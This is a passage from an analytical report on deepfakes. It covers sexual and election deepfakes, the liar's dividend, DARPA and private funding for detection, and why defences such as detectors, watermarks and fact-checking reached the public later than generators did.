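| Offence demonstrated (O₁) | A Reddit user opens a forum for face-swapped pornography | November 2017 |
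| Offence in public hands (O₂) | FakeApp becomes available | January 2018 |
| Defence demonstrated (D₁) | PhotoDNA finds copies of known abuse images | 2009 |
| Defence in ordinary use (D₂) | American platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours | May 2026 |

The research lag is about minus eight years, and the deployment lag is eight years and four months. Counting StopNCII's launch as ordinary use would cut the deployment lag to just under four years, but victims had to know about the service and only some websites took part. Counting DeepNude as the start of public access, since it needed no technical skill, would make the deployment lag almost seven years.

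Efforts to prevent these images lag further behind than efforts to remove them. The EU's ban, the broadest attempt to stop generators from making them, began almost nine years after FakeApp. On its first day, nearly all of the leading sites, which had been receiving more than six million visits a month from the EU, were still open.

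## Election deepfakes and the harm that was predicted

While sexual deepfakes were spreading, many public warnings concerned elections. In 2018 two American law professors, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, circulated an article that described two dangers. A forger could release a fake of a candidate just before a vote, leaving too little time to refute it. And once people knew that convincing fakes existed, a politician caught on a genuine recording could dismiss it as fake. Chesney and Citron called this benefit to liars the "liar's dividend".

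Events in Gabon soon suggested that suspicion alone could do damage. President Ali Bongo had been ill abroad for two months when his government released a video of his New Year's address at the end of 2018. He looked stiff, and some opponents called the video a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup, saying the address had deepened their doubts about his fitness to govern. Forensic analysts later found no clear sign of manipulation. But Bongo really was ill, so the rumour was at most part of the soldiers' motive.

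Similar warnings about elections came when GPT-2 appeared in 2019, again before the 2020 American election, and again when Meta released its LLaMA language model in 2023. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term global risk. Dozens of countries held national elections that year, so researchers could test the forecast.

### Seventy-eight cases from 2024

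WIRED magazine kept a database of known uses of AI in the 2024 elections around the world. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan sorted all 78 cases in the database by intent. They classed faked statements by candidates as deceptive, but not parodies, openly translated speeches or chatbots' unintended errors.

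Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no intent to deceive. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, they seemed to want better campaign material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and the other 35 were attempts at political deception worldwide. At least one video in the database turned out to show a hired actor, with no AI involved.

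Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that making each deceptive item without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. An impersonator could have recorded the New Hampshire robocall. Forgers also had cheaper methods, known as cheap fakes. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris to make her sound drunk, and someone else cut the word "not" from a video of the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which recorded misinformation about the American election, found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1.

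The cost argument is convincing for a single fake aimed at millions of people, but weaker for a thousand fakes aimed at a thousand small groups. Those might cost $300,000 with hired actors, but only $1,000 at the robocall's price of one dollar each. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that reaching people is the hard part, and AI doesn't make that cheaper.

A list of known cases also misses whatever people shared privately or never recognised as fake. But other researchers found little too. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted only 27 AI fakes that went viral, 16 in the British general election and 11 across the French and European Parliament elections. It found almost no evidence that AI had affected the results, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* (2024). The Abundance Institute, an American think tank, tracked the US election for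 42 weeks and found no evidence that generative AI had harmed it.

The most successful falsehoods of that autumn did not depend on AI. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says that AI did not drive the spread of the story about immigrants eating pets or the false claims about hurricane relief. In the same article, the political scientist Daniel Schiff says that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties, which a count of deceived voters would not measure.

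### The Slovak recording

The case closest to an election-eve forgery had happened a year earlier. On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and a journalist seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Both said the conversation was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovakia's 48-hour pre-election silence period limited what journalists and politicians could say in reply. Robert Fico's party, Smer, won with 22.9% of the vote, against 18.0% for Progressive Slovakia.

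Some commentators concluded that a deepfake recording had swung the election against Progressive Slovakia. The party's defeat looked more suspicious because exit polls had put it ahead. But exit polls question people who have already voted, so the recording can't explain why the official result differed from them. Polls before the vote had pointed to a close race.

The recording could have reversed the order of the two parties by itself only if it moved about 2.5% of all voters from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or roughly one in eight of the people who would otherwise have voted for Progressive Slovakia. If it only persuaded them to stay at home, the share would have had to be more than one in five. Effects that large seem unlikely, but nobody measured how many voters heard the recording or believed it. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation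 Review* in 2024 that the attention to the recording obscured older causes, such as politicians who spread falsehoods themselves and Slovaks' distrust of institutions.

### Experiments on the liar's dividend

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested the other danger in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. The basic design was as follows:

1. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician, either from a written report or from a video.
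2. The researchers randomly chose which response from the politician each participant saw. It could be a false claim that the story was fake, an apology, or silence.
3. Participants said how much they supported the politician, and the researchers compared the groups.

The false claims came in two forms. One suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other rallied supporters by blaming the story on the politician's opponents. Both raised support for the politician, including among voters of the other party, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing. In a further experiment, a fact-check eliminated the gain.

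The false claims worked against written reports but largely failed against video. They also didn't reduce participants' general trust in the media. At the time, then, the liar's dividend came from ordinary doubt about news stories, which politicians had exploited long before deepfakes.

The result for video may not last. The preprint *The Liar's Dividend* (2023) had already reported it, so participants watched the videos before convincing video generators were widely available. People then had good reason to believe what they saw. If they now doubt video as much as they doubted text, the same lie could work against both.

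Politicians have tried to dismiss real images as fakes. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally in Detroit was AI-generated. Thousands of people had been there and several news organisations had filmed the crowd, so the claim was easy to refute. The same claim about a recording of a private conversation with no other witnesses would be harder to refute.

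### Better generators in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. She denied it, Meta removed the video, and she still won with 63% of the vote. With so wide a margin, the result can't show whether the video had a small effect.

In the American midterms of November 2026 the largest visible users of AI were the campaigns themselves. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published several counts of ads made or altered with AI:

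| Count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 52% |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | Over 70% |

The May figures are from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the September figures are mainly from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October count is from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026), and the October share without a disclaimer is from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the final total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle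 and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

Disclaimers became less common as the number of ads grew. If the 33 ads from May are among the 164 from September, only about 27% of the new ones had a disclaimer, compared with 48% of the original 33. The true share is probably even lower, because the researchers found the ads partly by searching for disclaimers. The growth since 2024 is less certain. A total 3,000 times smaller would put the 2024 figure at about $62,000, which may be low partly because few people were looking for such ads then.

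Many of these ads were not deepfakes, since the count includes any ad with AI-generated visuals, but some were realistic. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee published an ad in which an AI-generated James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, appeared to call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat (Reuters, *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, 2026). His opponent, Ken Paxton, later released another ad, which was based on Talarico's real statements but changed some of the wording and left out context, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026).

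People who warned about deepfakes in 2018 mostly imagined a hidden forger with one devastating video. The Texas ads instead came from known sponsors who could pay to show them repeatedly. Sponsors spent an average of about $620,000 on each ad in the October count, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that reaching an audience costs far more than making a fake. But none of these totals measures whether the ads changed any votes.

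### Defences that were already in place

One explanation for why the predicted catastrophe didn't happen is that societies already had defences against political lies. A fact-checker can refute a fake withdrawal announcement by phoning the candidate, without analysing pixels. Rival campaigns and journalists can also ask who made a recording and where the speaker was at the time. These checks work equally well against a perfect fake. Similarly, Ahmed reports that AI chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, although most couldn't recognise AI-generated media.

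Voters' loyalties also limit a fake's effect. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people seek out claims that fit what they already believe and resist those that don't. A fake therefore mostly reaches people who had already decided how to vote, and a cruder one would satisfy them just as well. They add that this reasoning applies best to polarised countries with close races, where both sides already reach voters effectively. The argument is presumably weakest for primaries and local contests, where party loyalty gives voters little guidance and few reporters check claims.

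Governments and companies had also made some preparations. PolitiFact cites laws in 16 states and the platforms' disclosure rules, and some experts it interviewed thought these had helped in 2024. Technology companies had signed the Munich accord that February. It is hard to say how much any of this contributed, since nobody can observe the fakes that people decided not to make.

Some of these defences have since changed. At least 29 states now restrict AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), but no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose its use. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws for the many ads without a disclaimer. Meta and X have replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users, Reuters reports. Some propagandists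 have also found a way to reach people, by placing stories in outlets that already have readers. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets.

### Losing trust in genuine evidence

Other researchers think election results are the wrong place to look for the harm. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that the main danger is dishonest people dismissing something real as a deepfake. He added that people who see a lot of artificial media may care less about what is true. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

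A fake can also influence people who know it is fake. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor says that seeing a politician do something bad in an ad may leave viewers with negative feelings even if they recognise the ad as synthetic. The effect could also help a politician. In Indonesia, the party Golkar used AI to make the late dictator Suharto appear to endorse its candidates, Michigan Public (2024) reported. Viewers would have known he was dead, so a disclaimer would have told them little.

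The evidence for a slow loss of trust is mostly about what people fear. More than half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in September 2025 that they weren't confident they could detect AI-generated content, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Experts warn of political campaigns made fake by AI* (2026). In a Marist poll the following March, 85% expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that election officials regard public trust as their most valuable asset and worry that such content will undermine it. But doubting one's ability to spot fakes is reasonable, given how badly volunteers do in tests, and doesn't mean that someone rejects genuine evidence.

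*Don't Panic Yet*, a long review of the evidence, raises the possibility that alarm about AI in elections itself reduces people's trust in democracy and satisfaction with it. Americans' trust in politicians and institutions was also falling for other reasons. A fall in trust after 2018 would therefore not show that deepfakes had caused it.

The experiments by Schiff and colleagues are some evidence against a general decline in trust, because false claims of fakery left trust in the media unchanged. However, each participant took only a short survey, and the fear is about years of exposure.

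### What data would settle it

Researchers could test the two explanations with better data:

- **Exposure and votes.** Platforms could record which voters saw which fakes, and researchers could question the same people before and after. If existing defences are enough, deepfakes should change few votes and have no more effect than ordinary attack ads.
- **Rejection of genuine clips.** Researchers could show a panel of people real and fake clips every year and track the share of real clips they reject, which was 24% in the 2026 study by Shykula and colleagues. If trust is eroding, this share should rise, especially for clips that embarrass a politician the viewer supports.
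- **The liar's dividend today.** Someone could repeat the video experiment with viewers who have seen the generators of 2026. If calling a real video fake now protects a politician, the old advantage of video evidence has gone.
- **Denials.** A public list of genuine recordings that politicians have dismissed as AI, with what happened to each politician, would show how often the tactic works outside a survey.

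Much of this evidence is harder to collect than it was a few years ago. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* reports that researchers have lost access to large-scale data on what people see on social media, and that the platforms' archives of political ads have gaps. Its New York University team also asked the public to send in examples, but received very few from political consultants, possibly because voters dislike AI in campaigns.

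### The four dates

If we treat fact-checking as the defence against political deepfakes, the dates are:

| Date | Event | When |
|---|---|---|
| Offence demonstrated (O₁) | Face2Face transfers expressions in live video | 2016 |
| Offence in public hands (O₂) | FakeApp becomes available | January 2018 |
| Defence demonstrated (D₁) | FactCheck.org starts checking American politicians' claims | December 2003 |
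| Defence in ordinary use (D₂) | Facebook starts marking posts that fact-checkers dispute | December 2016 |

The research lag is about minus 12 years and the deployment lag is minus 13 months, so the defence was in use before the offence. This result depends on counting an institution built to deal with ordinary lies as the defence. If we count deepfake detectors or signed recordings instead, the deployment lag is positive.

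The dates also don't show how well the defence worked or whether it lasted. Facebook's fact-checking programme exempted politicians' own posts and ads, so it would not have covered most of the AI ads of 2026. Meta ended the programme in the United States in 2025, before those ads appeared.

The lag between offensive and defensive tools does not measure harm, which also depends on how many fakes people make, who sees them and what they do to their targets. FakeApp gave the public a tool for both sexual and political deepfakes in the same month. A sexual deepfake hurts the woman in it even if it is crude and nobody believes it. A political deepfake can change an election only if it reaches many voters and alters what they do, while opponents and reporters try to expose it.

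## Who paid for generation and who paid for defence

One common explanation for late defences is that too little money went into them. Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, made a similar argument when explaining why the company had set up its Deepfake Detection Challenge. According to Engadget, he told reporters that smart researchers were working hard on better deepfakes "without the commensurate sort of investment in detection". The surviving figures are incomplete but good enough to test this explanation.

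### DARPA's budget, year by year

DARPA's spending on detection is the best documented. The agency's budget books list its Media Forensics programme, MediFor, from fiscal 2016 (October 2015 to September 2016). DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017) gives the figure for that year, and the February 2018 edition gives those for fiscal 2017 and 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2020), a briefing for members of Congress, and its updates in 2021, 2022 and 2023 cover later years and MediFor's successor, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor).

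| Fiscal year | MediFor ($ million) | SemaFor ($ million) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17.0 | – | Reported afterwards |
| 2017 | 19.1 | – | Reported afterwards |
| 2018 | 28.9 | – | Planned |
| 2019 | 17.5 | – | Received |
| 2020 | 5.3 | 9.7 | Received |
| 2021 | No figure | 19.7 | Received |
| 2022 | – | 21.0 | Worked out from the 2023 request |
| 2023 | – | 22 | Worked out from the 2024 request |
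| 2024 | – | 18 | Requested |

The total is about $178 million over nine years, or $20 million a year. DARPA often received less than it requested. It got $17.5 million of the $23.0 million it requested for MediFor in 2019, and about $22 million of the $28.9 million it requested for SemaFor in 2023.

About $36 million of the total was for fiscal 2016 and 2017, which ended a month before the Reddit user opened the first deepfake forum. The peak of $28.9 million was not a response to deepfakes either, because DARPA had requested exactly that sum in May 2017. The 2018 plans in that month's budget book cover editing software and heavily compressed files. The February 2018 edition adds synthetic media made with "generative adversarial techniques", or GANs.

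Spending then fell to $15.0 million for both programmes together in 2020, while deepfakes were spreading. DARPA explained the planned cut in 2019 by saying that development was winding down and testing for future users was starting. The budget followed the programme's timetable, which DARPA had set before deepfakes appeared.

Most of this money was not meant to protect the public directly. DARPA built MediFor "for military and intelligence purposes" and planned to hand the results to military commands and intelligence agencies. SemaFor's aims were broader. According to DARPA's *SemaFor*, the programme looked for mistakes of meaning, such as mismatched earrings on a generated face, because a forger would have to get every detail right while a defender needed to find only one error. DARPA wanted to make forgery harder than detection, but this approach depended on generators continuing to make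 such mistakes, and newer ones make fewer.

A few of the contracts are public. SRI International, a research institute, got $11 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SRI to develop new algorithms to help detect and defeat false information*. HigherGov, a contract database, lists a contract worth up to $11.2 million for PAR Government Systems, which supplied the data and ran the evaluations. Lockheed Martin's contract for a working prototype eventually reached $37.2 million. Adding these sums to the table would count money twice, because the programme's budget was meant to pay for such contracts.

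### Prizes, grants and donations

Facebook's contest is the best-known private contribution. The company dedicated more than $10 million to it "in awards and grants", according to Facebook AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site*, and Amazon offered up to $1 million in cloud-computing credits. Only $1 million of Facebook's money was for prizes. Engadget describes the $10 million as Facebook's spending on the contest, for which the company also hired more than 3,500 actors to appear in 38.5 days' worth of video, so a good part of the money may have gone on making the data. Facebook's revenue in 2019 was about $70.7 billion, or about $10 million every 75 minutes.

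Other defensive money came in smaller amounts:

- The Knight Foundation gave WITNESS $320,000 in 2013 for InformaCam, one of its apps for verifiable photos and video. This was almost five years before the first deepfakes.
- The Federal Trade Commission's voice-cloning prizes came to $35,000 in 2024.
- OpenAI and Microsoft announced a $2 million fund in May 2024, mainly for public education about AI. The coalition behind Content Credentials was among the recipients.

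Some of the spending on defence cannot be determined. The European Union has paid for verification tools since at least 2016, through research projects such as InVID and later vera.ai, but these projects also built search tools and aids for fact-checkers, so their budgets would overstate spending on detectors. In Britain, the Home Office helped run a deepfake detection challenge in 2024, but there is no comparable public account of its costs. A 2020 US law directed the National Science Foundation and NIST to support research on the output of GANs, but the Congressional Research Service gives no sum for either agency. Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC do not list spending on provenance separately in their accounts.

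### Money for generators

Much early research on synthetic faces was unrelated to deception. In 1997 Christoph Bregler and two colleagues at Interval Research, a private laboratory in California, presented Video Rewrite, which changed a speaker's lip movements to match a new soundtrack. They suggested using it to dub films. Film studios later paid for digital actors, but they budget by the film and do not publish what they spend on such techniques.

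Taxpayers also funded some of the research on generation. Face2Face (2016) acknowledges grants from the German Research Foundation and the European Research Council. These grants supported computer graphics research in general, so counting them as public funding for deepfakes would be misleading.

Private investors arrived once generators had customers. The following amounts come from the companies' own announcements between 2021 and early 2025:

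| Company | Business | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Image generation | $101 million | October 2022 |
| ElevenLabs | Synthetic voices | $180 million | January 2025 |
| Synthesia | Video presenters | $180 million | January 2025 |
| Runway | Video generation | $308 million | April 2025 |
| Truepic | Signed photographs | $26 million | September 2021 |
| Pindrop | Voice security | $100 million (a loan) | July 2024 |
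| Reality Defender | Deepfake detection | $33 million | October 2024 |
| GetReal | Deepfake detection | $17.5 million | March 2025 |

These examples show a clear difference in scale, though their totals do not measure the two industries. ElevenLabs raised about as much in one round as DARPA budgeted for media forensics in nine years. Pindrop's loan is the exception on the defensive side, but Pindrop also sells much besides deepfake detection.

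The largest developers disclose the least about their spending on generation and defence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $49 billion of research and development in 2024, but that total covers everything from search to self-driving cars. The company does not say how much went to its image and video generators or to its SynthID watermark. We therefore can't calculate the ratio that Schroepfer complained about for the companies where it matters most.

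### Who benefits and who pays

Generators are easy to sell. A publisher who needs an audiobook can pay ElevenLabs to generate one. If someone else uses the same service to imitate a grandson's voice and defraud his grandparent, the grandparent bears the loss, which isn't reflected in ElevenLabs' price or its accounts.

When a website removes a fake, it protects the person depicted and everyone who would have seen it, whether or not they paid. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept from benefiting. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. A company buys a defence if its own gain exceeds the cost, but the defence is worth buying for society whenever everyone's combined gain exceeds the cost.

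Suppose that scanning every upload would cost a social network $5 million a year and give 20 million people protection worth 50 cents each. The total benefit would be $10 million, so the scanning would be worth doing. But if a cleaner site brought in only $1 million more from advertisers, the network would lose $4 million by paying for the scanner. A bank that spent the same $5 million to avoid $8 million of its own fraud losses would gain $3 million, so it would buy the scanner immediately.

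This explains the market for detectors fairly well. Pindrop sells to call centres, and other detection companies look for customers among banks and employers who want to check that applicants in video interviews are real. These customers bear the loss if a fake succeeds. Newspaper readers and grandparents who might receive a fake call also bear losses, but there are many of them, their individual losses are usually small or unlikely, and few would pay for a subscription to prevent them.

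TrueMedia.org, the free checking service, served that second group with funding from a foundation set up by Uber co-founder Garrett Camp. It closed in January 2025, after the American election it had been built for, and published its code. Researchers can still use the code, but voters who want to check a suspicious video need a running service.

Detectors are an imperfect example of a public good, because their makers can easily refuse access to people who don't pay. Makers also have a reason besides profit to limit access, since any additional user may be a forger testing a fake, and this caution accounts for some of what looks like market failure.

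The law can also move the cost to someone able to prevent the harm. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to repay up to £85,000 to customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. The loss was previously the customer's, but now a bank can save money by noticing that a cloned voice has deceived its genuine customer.

### What happened when SemaFor ended

DARPA's SemaFor programme needed a new source of money in 2024. In March, with the programme in its last phase, DARPA announced in *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) that the research had produced hundreds of analytical tools and methods and had reduced the risk of developing them further, and it called on companies and universities to take over. To help them, the agency opened a catalogue of free software and launched AI FORCE, a series of public contests to build programs that distinguish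 AI-generated pictures from genuine ones.

The programme ended in September 2024. That December, after eight years of research, DARPA was still working out who would buy the results. A slide presentation from that month (DARPA, 2024) described a partnership with a major news outlet and a company that works with Hollywood, and workshops to assess commercial uses for tools that analyse the meaning of media.

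In March 2025 DARPA handed work on deepfake defence to the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, under a cooperative research agreement. According to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), the institute would run AI FORCE, announce the results and award research grants at academic conferences. DARPA did not state an amount. Under American law a federal agency can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to this kind of agreement but cannot give its partner money, so the institute presumably had to fund the grants from other sources.

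Two months later DARPA hired Aptima, which had led testing and evaluation for SemaFor, to bring the tools to market. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* gives no value for the contract. Aptima's tasks were to identify viable markets, build prototypes that work outside classified settings, and approach possible users. The article describes browser extensions for ordinary people and connections to YouTube, X and TikTok only as possibilities. Of the potential customers, ordinary people and video platforms also have the least reason to pay.

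Some public funding continued. In August 2024, a month before the programme closed, the Air Force Research Laboratory gave Lockheed Martin a further $19.3 million order to finish the prototype by October 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to finish prototype system to detect and defeat disinformation* (2024). That figure was a ceiling. The government committed only $395,000 at the time, about 2%, according to the contract notice in Defense Daily.

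A fixed-term programme suits an invention that keeps working once it is built. Detectors need constant retraining, but SemaFor closed a year before OpenAI released Sora 2.

### Did too little money cause the lag?

The history of face swaps counts against the explanation that defence lagged because it had less money. DARPA had budgeted $36 million for detecting manipulated media before the first deepfakes circulated. FakeApp's anonymous developer needed almost no money, because the program used TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning software, and ran on graphics chips that many people had bought for video games. The forgers reached the public first even though the defenders had far more money of their own.

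Forgers benefited for free from the billions spent developing AI software and chips, and so did defenders, whose detectors run on the same chips. This general investment lowered the cost of both forgery and detection, and very little of it was aimed at misuse, so it is weak evidence that underfunding held defenders back.

Some of the funding is also hard to classify as offensive or defensive. DARPA (2021) lists NVIDIA among SemaFor's research teams, as a supplier of generation algorithms, and Google as an adviser on threats to large internet platforms. Two of the researchers behind Face2Face later helped build FaceForensics++, a training set for detectors, partly with DARPA's money. The money spent on Grover paid for both a generator and the basis of a detector. If funders had refused to support generation, they would also have lost some of the defensive work.

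Funding explains the lag in deployment better than any lag in research. Nearly all the defensive money with a published figure went to inventing and testing methods, or to companies that sell to businesses. Hardly any went to giving working defences to people who can't buy them. Another $100 million spent the way DARPA spent the first $178 million would probably have given intelligence analysts better tools without making the grandmother's telephone any safer.

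Some missing defences would also have cost very little. Instagram, for example, could have labelled many more AI-generated posts in March 2026 by reading the marks already in the files. Its owner, Meta, had spent $10 million on the Deepfake Detection Challenge.

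## Why the lag was long in some cases and short in others

A shortage of money better explains why defences were delivered late than why they were invented late, but other causes may also have delayed them. To help compare the explanations, the table lists the seven cases, with the two dates for the offence (O₁ and O₂) before the two for the defence (D₁ and D₂).

| Fake and defence | O₁ | O₂ | D₁ | D₂ | Research lag | Deployment lag | Coverage now |
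|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes: signed photographs | 2016 | Jan 2018 | Nov 1993 | Not yet | −22 years | Almost 9 years so far | Low, since most uploads lose the record |
| Deepfakes: detectors | 2016 | Jan 2018 | June 2018 | By June 2020 | 2 years | At most 29 months | Under 10% of recent fakes in a 2026 test |
| Cloned voices: detectors | Sept 2016 | Jan 2023 | Sept 2015 | Not yet for ordinary calls | −12 months | 47 months so far | Hardly any calls to families |
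| Machine-written text: detectors | Feb 2019 | Nov 2022 | May 2019 | Apr 2023 | 3 months | 5 months | Many university essays, little else |
| AI-generated pictures: watermarks and labels | Jan 2021 | Aug 2022 | 2017 | By Oct 2025 | −42 months | At most 38 months | Roughly 5% to 25%, depending on the platform |
| Sexual deepfakes: removal | Nov 2017 | Jan 2018 | 2009 | May 2026 | −8 years | 8 years 4 months | Only images that someone reports |
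| Election deepfakes: fact-checking | 2016 | Jan 2018 | Dec 2003 | Dec 2016 | −12 years | −13 months | Reduced since Meta ended its US programme in 2025 |

Researchers demonstrated the defence before the offence in five of the seven cases, but the offence reached the public first in six. The median offensive technique took about two years to get from demonstration to the public, while the median defence has taken more than eleven.

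Leaving elections aside, the defences with the longest research leads, signed photographs and removal, also had the longest deployment lags. The two defences that researchers demonstrated after the offence, detectors for video and for text, came into use soonest. Early research presumably didn't cause the delay. A more likely reason for the difference is that the detectors were programs that one company could add to its own service.

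Researchers have also mostly studied how to make and detect deepfakes. *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of 212 works, found that 75% dealt with these topics and 12% with distribution, provenance or removal. None measured how long a deepfake circulates before someone detects it.

Detection was the wrong kind of defence against sexual deepfakes and election deepfakes. Victims of sexual deepfakes already knew they were fake. In elections, reporters, rival campaigns and voters' party loyalties probably did more to limit the harm than any detection program. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors from universities, governments and companies on real political deepfakes, and most performed poorly.

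The four dates don't fit elections well. The table uses fact-checking because it has a starting date, but other defenses, such as party loyalty and the habit of phoning a candidate to check a story, don't have one.

### Detectors learn from old fakes

One explanation is that detectors are trained on older fakes and so fail on newer ones. Evidence from video detectors supports this. Of 50 video detectors that the survey examined, 34 had no reported test on diffusion models or other recent generators. For 18 of the 50, a main test of performance on unfamiliar fakes was to train the detector on a 2019 collection of face manipulations and test it on one from 2020.

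Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, investigated what such detectors learn. A face-swapping program usually finishes by blending the new face into the original frame:

I = M × F + (1 − M) × B

Here I is the finished picture, F the new face, B the original frame, and M a mask that is 1 inside the face and 0 outside it. Blending can leave slight mismatches where the new face meets the original frame.

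To see how much detectors depend on these mismatches, the team took genuine videos, brightened each person's face by 10% and pasted it back, without using AI. A leading detector separated these videos from unedited ones with an AUC above 96%. When the team blurred the edge of the pasted face, the detector needed a brightness change of about 60% to do as well. The detector had learned to find the seam around a pasted face, which a fully generated video doesn't have.

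Old training data explains the low coverage of detectors better than it explains why defences arrive late. Signing photographs has the longest deployment lag in the table, even though better generators don't weaken signatures.

### Ten times the money in 2015

Cloned voices give some support to the idea that defenses lagged because defenders had too little money, since someone would have to pay to put detectors on household telephones. But a lack of money doesn't explain the shortage of labels on Instagram, which could have added many more at little cost.

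If DARPA had started its media forensics programme in late 2015 with ten times its actual budget, or about $170 million for the first year, it still could not have bought examples of fakes that no generator could yet make. But it might have paid for a detector that didn't need them. Yermakov and colleagues trained such a detector on 25,000 genuine faces and no deepfakes. A program slightly altered a copy of each face and blended it back into the same picture, which created artificial seams. The detector had the best average performance on 15 collections of face swaps and similar fakes from 2019 to 2025.

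The artificial seams were often better training material than real deepfakes. A detector trained on the fakes in DeepSpeak 2.0 had an average AUC of 68% on other collections. Replacing those fakes with artificially blended versions of the genuine videos raised the average to 90%.

A well-funded laboratory could perhaps have built a cruder version of the 2026 detector before FakeApp appeared and eliminated the two-year research lag for face swaps. It would have been cruder because the 2026 detector starts from a large vision model that nobody had in 2015. It would also have done little against today's fully generated scenes.

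Larger training sets might not have helped much either. *Scaling Laws for Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that detectors improve predictably as researchers add more sources of genuine faces or more methods of making fakes. But when *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) added about 14 million images from that study's collection to its own 2.3 million, its performance on deepfakes fell by 4.9%. The paper's explanation is that the balance and quality of the training data matter more than the amount. A laboratory in 2015 could have afforded millions of images but would have had few generators with which to make varied fakes.

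DARPA could have achieved more by spending the money on delivery, for example by paying camera makers to sign pictures and websites to preserve and display the signatures. This might have shortened the longest lag in the table. But few people in 2015 would have supported it, because the first deepfakes were still two years away and two camera makers had recently given up on signing pictures.

### When both sides spend more

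Increasing defensive spending may not help if forgers also spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled what happens when both sides increase their investment. In their model of cyberattacks, a program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, and a defender independently finds and repairs D. If neither A nor D exceeds N, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

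A × (N − D) ÷ N.

Suppose there are ten flaws, and the attacker and defender invest equally in finding them. If each finds two at random, the attacker has on average 1.6 flaws that the defender missed. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. If each finds eight, it falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. Growing investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

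We can apply this model to video by treating each generator as a flaw that defenders repair by training on its output. Two of the model's assumptions then look doubtful. The first is that no new flaws appear, but the seven video generators that Shykula and colleagues tested came out within nine months of one another. The second is that a repaired flaw is harmless. When the team retrained a detector on each of three generators in turn, its AUC on new clips made in the same way by the same generator was only 78% to 83%. The detector had only 71 fake clips from each generator to train on, so more would probably help.

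Video detection may therefore be closer to missile defence, where Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growing investment to keep favouring the attacker. If defenders fire one interceptor at each missile and 80% of interceptors hit, 200 of 1,000 missiles get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, 2,000 get through. Similarly, if a website scans every upload but its detector misses a fifth of fakes, ten times as many fakes will get through when forgers post ten times as many.

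Better-equipped defenders can sometimes compensate by keeping their tools better than the attackers'. But *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that this advantage may disappear as a technology approaches its maximum performance. Fakes would reach that maximum when they were statistically identical to genuine footage.

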